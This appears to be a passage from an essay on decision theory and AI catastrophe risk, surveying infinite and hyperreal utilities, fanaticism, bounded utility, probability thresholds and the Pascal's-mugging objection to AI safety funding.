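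Relative utilities deal with both problems. Someone might refuse to gamble a half-saved ozone layer on any chance of saving all of it if losing meant total destruction. The same person might take the gamble if losing meant keeping a quarter of the layer. With total destruction as the base-point, half the layer has a relative utility of 1 compared with the whole. With a quarter of the layer as the base-point, it has a relative utility between 0 and 1, so ordinary trade-offs are possible. A funder could likewise refuse to accept any extra risk of extinction for a richer future, but still weigh one recoverable setback against another. However, the method depends on someone choosing a suitable base-point.

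### Infinite worlds and infinite futures

An infinite total can also exist before anyone acts. Bostrom points out that current cosmology makes an infinite universe likely. One person can add or remove only a finite amount of good, which leaves an infinite total unchanged. Bostrom argues that this leads to paralysis, because a moral theory that adds up all the good and bad then implies that it doesn't matter whether someone causes another holocaust or prevents one. One can avoid the infinity in Pascal's case by denying that heaven has infinite value, but a theory that adds up the value of an infinite universe can't avoid infinite totals.

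Applied to AI, the paralysis reverses the argument from infinite stakes, so that extinction would count for nothing instead of outweighing everything. If the universe already contains infinite good and bad, and the loss of humanity is finite, then an AI catastrophe would not change either total.

Bostrom's most powerful fix for the way totals are calculated uses hyperreal numbers, which one can write as endless sequences of ordinary numbers. The sequence (5, 5, 5, …) is just 5, while (1, 2, 3, …) is an infinite number he calls ω. To value a world, he lists the running totals of the good at its locations. A world with one unit everywhere has running totals (1, 2, 3, 4, …), so it is worth ω. Raising the second location from 1 to 3 changes the totals to (1, 4, 5, 6, …), which is ω + 2, so a finite improvement again raises the world's value.

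He can also compare gambles. For example, one act yields ω + 2 for certain, and another yields ω with probability p and ω + 3 otherwise. The second act is worth ω + 3(1 − p), so it is better than the first only if p is below 1/3.

The fix has odd consequences. A world that repeats the values 1, −2, 1 for ever has running totals of 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0 and so on. Whether it is better than, worse than or as good as an empty world depends on an arbitrary technical choice, called an ultrafilter, of which infinite sets of positions count as "almost all". Moving infinitely many people around can also make a world better or worse without making anyone happier or sadder.

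Ord, who suggested the approach to Bostrom in 2004, turned it into a general method for infinite sums in 2025. One unit of value a year for ever is worth ω, and two units a year are worth 2ω. A probability p of receiving kω is worth pkω, so a half chance of an infinite good is worth half as much as the good. The St Petersburg gamble is worth roughly log₂(ω), which is infinite but smaller than any positive ordinary fraction of ω. Ord calls such numbers lesser infinities. Any positive ordinary chance of an endless future worth ω is therefore better than the St Petersburg gamble.

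This matters for AI because lesser infinities can arise without assuming that humanity will last for ever. At a constant yearly extinction risk h, humanity can expect to survive about 1/h years. But if h is unknown, and every value from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, the average of 1/h is infinite because very small values of h contribute so much. Ord puts the expected duration on the order of log(ω) years. So uncertainty about a finite future can also make the stakes infinite, though still infinitely smaller than in a future worth ω.

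His method can also assign infinite losses to safety measures, so infinite risks are not always weighed against finite losses. Suppose each year is one unit better than the last, so that the future is worth 1 + 2 + 3 + …, or ω(ω + 1)/2. If pausing AI development delayed everything by a year, the series would become 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + …. Every year would then be one unit worse, for a total loss of ω. The pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by any positive ordinary amount, because that fraction of about ω²/2 is greater than ω.

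Ord lists six limitations. Some sums depend on the choice of ultrafilter. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is infinite and positive on some choices, but infinite and negative on others. There is not yet a principled reason to measure infinity in units of ω instead of some other hyperreal. The method also doesn't directly add up endless series whose terms are infinite. A funder would need such sums if there were infinitely many possible catastrophes, each infinitely bad.

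### The price of the repairs

None of these methods limits how much finite value a funder should sacrifice for a slightly better chance of an infinite good. Bostrom examines a rule that extends Schlesinger's. Under it, a funder maximises the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite bad, and uses finite values only to break ties. The rule would require an act that raised the probability of an infinite good by 0.00000000000001%, even if the act were certain to destroy a million human species across the galaxy. Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem, and the surreal and lexical repairs have it too. On the surreal scale, crossing a street, with its 10⁻³⁰ chance of global catastrophe, would still reduce expected value by 10⁻³⁰ω, which is infinite.

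A common reply is that far-fetched infinite possibilities cancel out, because for every story in which an act leads to infinite good, there is another in which it leads to infinite harm. Bostrom objects that the cancellation would have to be exact, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". Otherwise, a hunch that made one outcome very slightly more likely than the other would determine whether the act was judged good or bad.

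He considers the more hopeful possibility that the most likely infinite outcomes give us reason to act with ordinary decency. Perhaps humanity's descendants will discover how to create infinitely many happy people. Ending hunger would then be good partly because it makes a capable and well-meaning civilisation more likely. An AI catastrophe would destroy the chance of that discovery, but so might never building the AI that would make it. A funder would have to compare the probabilities of these two risks, because knowing that both are plausible wouldn't settle which matters more.

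Jackson and Rogers argue that people can sensibly compare infinite prizes by size as well as by probability, since an eternity of ecstasy is better than an eternity of mild contentment. Suppose the research programme gains 0.02ω, but the same money would cut the risk of an equally bad engineered pandemic by three percentage points. The pandemic work gains 0.03ω, so it is the better choice. A project that cuts the risk of a future worth −10ω by 0.3 percentage points also gains 0.03ω. When all the stakes are multiples of ω, one can divide by ω and calculate with finite numbers, so calling AI catastrophe infinitely bad gives work on it no advantage over other work with infinite stakes.

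Ignoring very small probabilities, much as Leben's plausibility threshold does, would restore some common-sense judgments. Bostrom doubts that any threshold would work, because one low enough to include the risk of a meltdown at a particular nuclear reactor would also include the possibility of an infinite universe.

Under some of the repairs, a finite cost can outweigh the benefit of an intervention that lowers the risk of catastrophe by only an infinitesimal amount. On the surreal scale, letters that lower the risk by 1/ω are worth about 1/ω × ω = 1 unit, so a campaign that costs five units is a waste of money. If the letters lower the risk by 1/√ω, they are worth about √ω, which is infinite. On the lexical scale, even a reduction of 1/ω outweighs every finite cost.

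Hájek takes this worry about the Wager from Graham Oppy. Someone who spreads belief evenly over infinitely many possible gods might give each an infinitesimal probability. Regularity allows this because it requires only positive probabilities. A funder could likewise give an infinitesimal probability of success to the most absurd proposals for preventing AI catastrophe. But Hájek finds it plausible that no human being really gives God's existence an infinitesimal probability, and it would be just as strange to give one to a letter campaign's success. One in 10³⁰ is not infinitesimal, and if catastrophe has value −ω, that chance of preventing it is enough to justify any finite expense.

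## Finite stakes, bounded utility and fanaticism, 2011 to 2026

The simplest way to stop a funder's options from tying is to treat the stakes as finite. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 10 billion people and only those deaths count. The research programme, which lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, then saves 0.02 × 10 billion = 200 million lives in expectation. The letter campaign saves 0.0000001 × 10 billion = 1,000, doing nothing saves none, and the reckless race adds 1 billion expected deaths.

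Costs also matter again, because finite stakes limit how much is worth spending on an intervention, while infinite stakes do not. If a charity could prevent a death from malaria for $2,000, the research would be worth funding at any price up to $400 billion, and the letters up to $2 million.

But finite stakes can still be enormous. With the 10¹⁶ possible future people in Häggström's example, the letters save a billion lives in expectation, and a campaign a billion times less effective saves one. This leads towards fanaticism, the view that for any sure finite good and any positive probability, some large enough good at that probability is better. (Bostrom used the word in 2011 for a similar preference for infinite goods. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, separates the two meanings.)

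Fanaticism differs from Hájek's tie. A fanatic who gives up a sure good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast one would still prefer a two-in-a-trillion chance, whereas in Hájek's tie the two chances are equally good.

### The devil's offers

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on.

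| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1/2 |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | about 1/100 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, since it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But someone who accepts all 50,000 has swapped a certain year for almost certain death that night. There are three ways to respond:

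- Accept every trade. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
- Refuse one of the trades. This is timidity: at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- Deny transitivity, the rule that when one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first must beat the third too. Each ticket can then be better than the one before, although the last is not better than the first.

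Beckstead and Thomas concentrate on the first two and find both implausible. One problem with fanaticism is that it leads back to infinite stakes. For any sure good, a fanatic prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some large enough finite payoff. The same chance of an infinite payoff is at least as good, so the fanatic must prefer that too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on a search for infinite value, even as they grow more certain that it will fail. So a fanatical funder who treats the stakes of AI catastrophe as finite still faces infinite stakes if some infinite payoff has a positive probability.

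Even so, the fanatic's options need not tie. Suppose the research programme prevents catastrophe in every situation where the letters would, and in some others. The two do equally well in the shared situations and the research does better in the others, so the research is better overall. Beckstead and Thomas use this kind of reasoning to argue that a higher chance of an infinite payoff beats a lower one. Ord objects to Hájek's tie on similar grounds. The reasoning does not involve multiplying anything by infinity, which makes it a strong argument against using the extended reals to compare such options.

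### Putting a limit on utility

Bounded utility is the most familiar form of timidity. Suppose catastrophe has utility 0 and no outcome, even an infinitely long and happy future, can have a utility above 1. The letters, which cut risk by one in ten million, are then worth at most 0.0000001, and the research programme at most 0.02, however many people might live in the future. A sure benefit worth more than 0.0000001 is therefore better than the letters.

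To see how this stops the devil, suppose n years of happy life have utility n/(n + 100). The starting ticket is worth about 0.01. The fifth trade leads to 100,000 years with probability 0.995, for an expected utility of 0.99402. The sixth would give a million years but has a slightly lower expected utility, 0.99392, so the dying person should stop after five trades.

The drawback is that the limit also affects ordinary finite choices. Ord objects that bounded utility forces people to change their values to solve a problem about infinity. For instance, they can no longer hold that creating an extra happy life is equally good no matter how many other people exist.

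Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the upper limit of utility, the first gamble is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

They are even more sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since further years of suffering don't seem to matter less and less. This is awkward for a funder who fears that AI might cause lasting misery, because if there is no limit on how bad misery can get, a tiny chance of enough of it can still outweigh any given finite benefit.

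Bounded utility also doesn't settle whether small cuts in extinction risk are worthwhile. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, considers someone who expects humanity to survive and flourish. For that person, a sure benefit will probably go to a world already near the upper limit of utility, where it adds almost nothing. Suppose survival is worth about 1 more than extinction, the risk of extinction is 1%, and a sure benefit would add 0.000001 to utility if humanity survives and 0.0001 if it doesn't. The benefit's expected value is about 0.000002. Cutting the extinction risk by one in 100,000 is worth about 0.00001, five times as much.

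A funder who is inclined to accept a limit on utility, but isn't certain of it, has another problem. Some philosophers treat uncertainty about moral theories like any other uncertainty, weighting each theory's utilities by the theory's probability and adding them up. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if one of those theories has unbounded utility, the weighted sum is unbounded too. On that approach, a funder with any confidence in a fanatical theory must act as a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas take this as a possible reason to reject the approach.

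### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to be timid is to treat small enough probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Leben's more recent plausibility test is similar. With infinite stakes, though, a threshold cannot rank the options whose probabilities exceed it.

Suppose a funder ignores all probabilities below one in a million. If the funder applies this rule to the probability of catastrophe, all four options pass, and each still has an expected value of −∞. If the funder applies it to the amount by which each option reduces that probability, the rule eliminates the letters. But a programme that cuts the risk by one in 100,000 still passes. It ties with the research programme, which is 2,000 times as effective, because 0.00001 × ∞ equals 0.02 × ∞.

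Finite stakes remove the tie, but thresholds have other problems. "Ten happy years" may have a probability of one half, while each of the countless exact ways those years might go falls below the threshold. Whether the years count then depends on how finely one describes them. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, which ignores the very best and very worst results of each gamble up to some total probability, except to break ties. This version still has an abrupt cutoff, so a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just short of the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life just above it.

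Tarsney's more important point for AI is that a grant slightly changes a probability of extinction that is neither tiny nor close to one. A rule that ignores the best and worst 0.01% of outcomes does not discount a cut in extinction risk from 10% to 9.99999%, because neither survival nor catastrophe is that unlikely. Most rules for ignoring small probabilities therefore don't restrain reasoning about extinction as people want them to.

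A funder could instead ignore small changes in probability. Tarsney proves that a general rule of this kind, which always prefers a fixed sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, can lead someone to prefer every step in a series that leaves things worse. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations, in each of which 1,001 people will be saved. A funder may save one more person in every situation in return for saving 1,001 fewer in the first. The gain is certain and the loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance, so a funder who ignores changes that small accepts. The funder then accepts the same offer for each of the other situations in turn. By the end, every situation has gained 1,000 people and lost 1,001, so only 1,000 will be saved whatever happens, one fewer than if the funder had refused every offer.

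### Should one simply accept fanaticism?

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that we should accept fanaticism. He describes a choice between spending $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain and spending it on research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people find it absurd to fund the research. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In experiments, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1-in-100 chance of being false as on one with a 1-in-a-million chance. This weakens the intuition against fanaticism but gives no reason to accept it.

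A better reason concerns distant places. Suppose one option has a 10% chance of creating a vast number of happy lives here, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 1,000. The first is obviously better. Suppose also that a remote galaxy, which neither option can affect, will contain 1,000 happy lives in exactly the situations in which the first option succeeds. Counting both places, the second option gives slightly more than a 10% chance of 1,000 lives, and the first gives exactly a 10% chance of vastly more. In at least one case of this form, a timid theory can't rank the first option higher, because on such a theory no payoff can make up for the slight drop in probability. The best choice here then depends on what happens in the galaxy. Beckstead and Thomas give this argument, and in Wilkinson's version the right choice today can depend on events in ancient Egypt.

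Russell (2021) replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the principle behind the argument can't be true in general if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Let W be the St Petersburg gamble with happy lives as its prizes, creating 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let X and Y each create 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities. W is better than either. If distant lives never affect the ranking, a W here and a W in the remote galaxy must be better than an X here and a Y there.

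But an extra coin toss can link the gambles. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. On tails, they swap. X and Y keep their original probabilities, yet together they always create as many lives as two copies of W, so the principle makes two copies of W better than themselves. Russell finds that narrower versions of the principle still support fanaticism, and says he doesn't know whether it is true.

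Kowalczyk's newer argument involves a boat that can either save one person on a small island for certain or try to save four on a large island, which it has a one-in-three chance of reaching. If nobody knows which of the five people is on which island, each has a 3/15 chance of rescue if the boat heads for the small island and a 4/15 chance if it heads for the large one. Everyone should therefore want it to head for the large island, and learning who is where shouldn't change which choice is better. By the same reasoning, a one-in-ten-million chance of saving 10 billion people is better than saving 900 others for certain.

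This is a good argument for caring about expected lives saved, and it doesn't rely on people who may never exist. However, it needs a known probability. Kowalczyk observes that a tiny margin of error in such a probability can greatly change the expected number of lives saved, so people may reasonably distrust particular fanatical conclusions even if fanaticism is true.

Tarsney prefers a middle position, on which rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. It allows people to have no settled preference between some long shots and some sure goods, as long as their choices aren't circular. This seems the most defensible of these positions, though it offers little guidance to a funder without a settled preference.

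### Finite futures with no expected value

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, assumes that every outcome has finite value, yet he still arrives at ∞ − ∞. The difficulty comes from distributions in which extreme outcomes are not rare enough. In one standard example, the Agnesi game, the probability density of a payoff v is

1 / (π(1 + v²)).

Payoffs between 10 and 100 contribute about 0.73 to the expected value, those between 100 and 1,000 contribute another 0.73, and so does every further tenfold range. The positive contributions therefore add up to ∞. The negative ones mirror them and add up to −∞, so the expected value is undefined, even though every payoff is finite.

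Wilkinson argues that the expected value of humanity's future might be undefined. If people settle space, the expansion of the universe will eventually carry some settlements so far apart that no disaster can spread between them. Extinction would then take a separate disaster in each place, so every new settlement would make it less likely. In his model, the settlements' combined lifespan is certain to be finite but has no upper limit, and huge totals are likely enough to make its expected value infinite. Because lives in the settlements might be good or bad on average, the positive and negative parts of the future's expected value are both infinite, and they have no defined sum.

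The model is speculative, and Wilkinson accepts that endless growth may be physically impossible. But like Pascal's wager, his argument needs only a positive probability that the model is right, because an undefined expected value stays undefined when mixed with anything else.

A project that makes humanity's survival more likely and the alternative of doing nothing each give some probability of this unruly future and otherwise a value of zero, so both have undefined expected values. If expected value is the only test, the project is neither better than, worse than, nor as good as doing nothing. Even two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are not equally good by this test, because an undefined quantity does not equal itself. If the options were tied, a funder could choose either one knowing that the other was no better, but they are incomparable, so the theory doesn't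 justify even that.

One way to avoid the problem is to be sensitive to risk. If utility rises slowly enough for very good outcomes and falls slowly enough for very bad ones, the extremes have less influence and the sums converge. Bounded utility always makes them converge, but Wilkinson asks whether someone who values every life equally can avoid the problem without bounding utility.

His alternative extends expected value theory. He arranges each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removes equal slices of probability from both ends, and calculates the expected difference between the options from what remains. If the difference settles on a limit as the slices shrink towards zero, the sign of that limit shows which option is better. Unlike some simpler extensions, this one can compare options that change the probability of extinction. It ranks the project above doing nothing if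 the future is more likely to be good than bad, and below doing nothing if the reverse is true. If the two are perfectly balanced, the options are equal.

This method restores comparisons but violates independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change their order. It also ranks any increase in the probability of a future that leans towards good, however small, above any finite benefit to people now alive. The research programme would still rank above the letters, but the letters would again be worth any finite sacrifice.

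### Is work on AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no evidence promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over a wallet. Critics sometimes say work on AI safety is like this. The online explainer *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* gives the usual answer, which is that people who worry about AI think disaster is quite plausible, perhaps even probable.

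The philosopher Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows that this answer is incomplete ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the toss so that everyone goes to heaven, in exchange for a wallet. The probability of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. The decision depends on the marginal probability, which is how much paying would change the chance of hell. In the funder's example, the risk starts at 10% for both interventions, but the research programme changes it by two percentage points and the letters change it by one part in ten million.

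Thornley thinks an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough that AI safety isn't a mugging, partly because most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. It is less clear how high the chance must be. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely guard or insure against one-in-a-million risks, and argues that probabilities at least that high shouldn't raise the worry. The research programme's chance of making a difference is well above that threshold, but the letters' chance is only a tenth of it.

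Some readers defended the usual answer. They said the argument is often about what a government or the whole world should do, and that if catastrophe is likely, collective action could probably reduce the risk a good deal. This is a fair reply when the question is about public policy, but it doesn't show that any particular person or grant will make a difference.

Another reply is that small contributions add up. If 200,000 campaigns each lowered the risk by one in ten million, together they would lower it by two percentage points, as much as the research programme. It would be odd to call each campaign a Pascal's mugging but the whole effort a good investment. This reply holds only if the contributions do add up, and 200,000 letter-writing campaigns might achieve no more than one if nobody reads the letters.

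A further objection is that safety work can also cause a catastrophe, and people in the field disagree about which projects do. The objection is especially serious for small effects. If the funder has overlooked a one-in-five-million chance that the letters provoke a disaster, the campaign loses 1,000 lives in expectation instead of saving 1,000.
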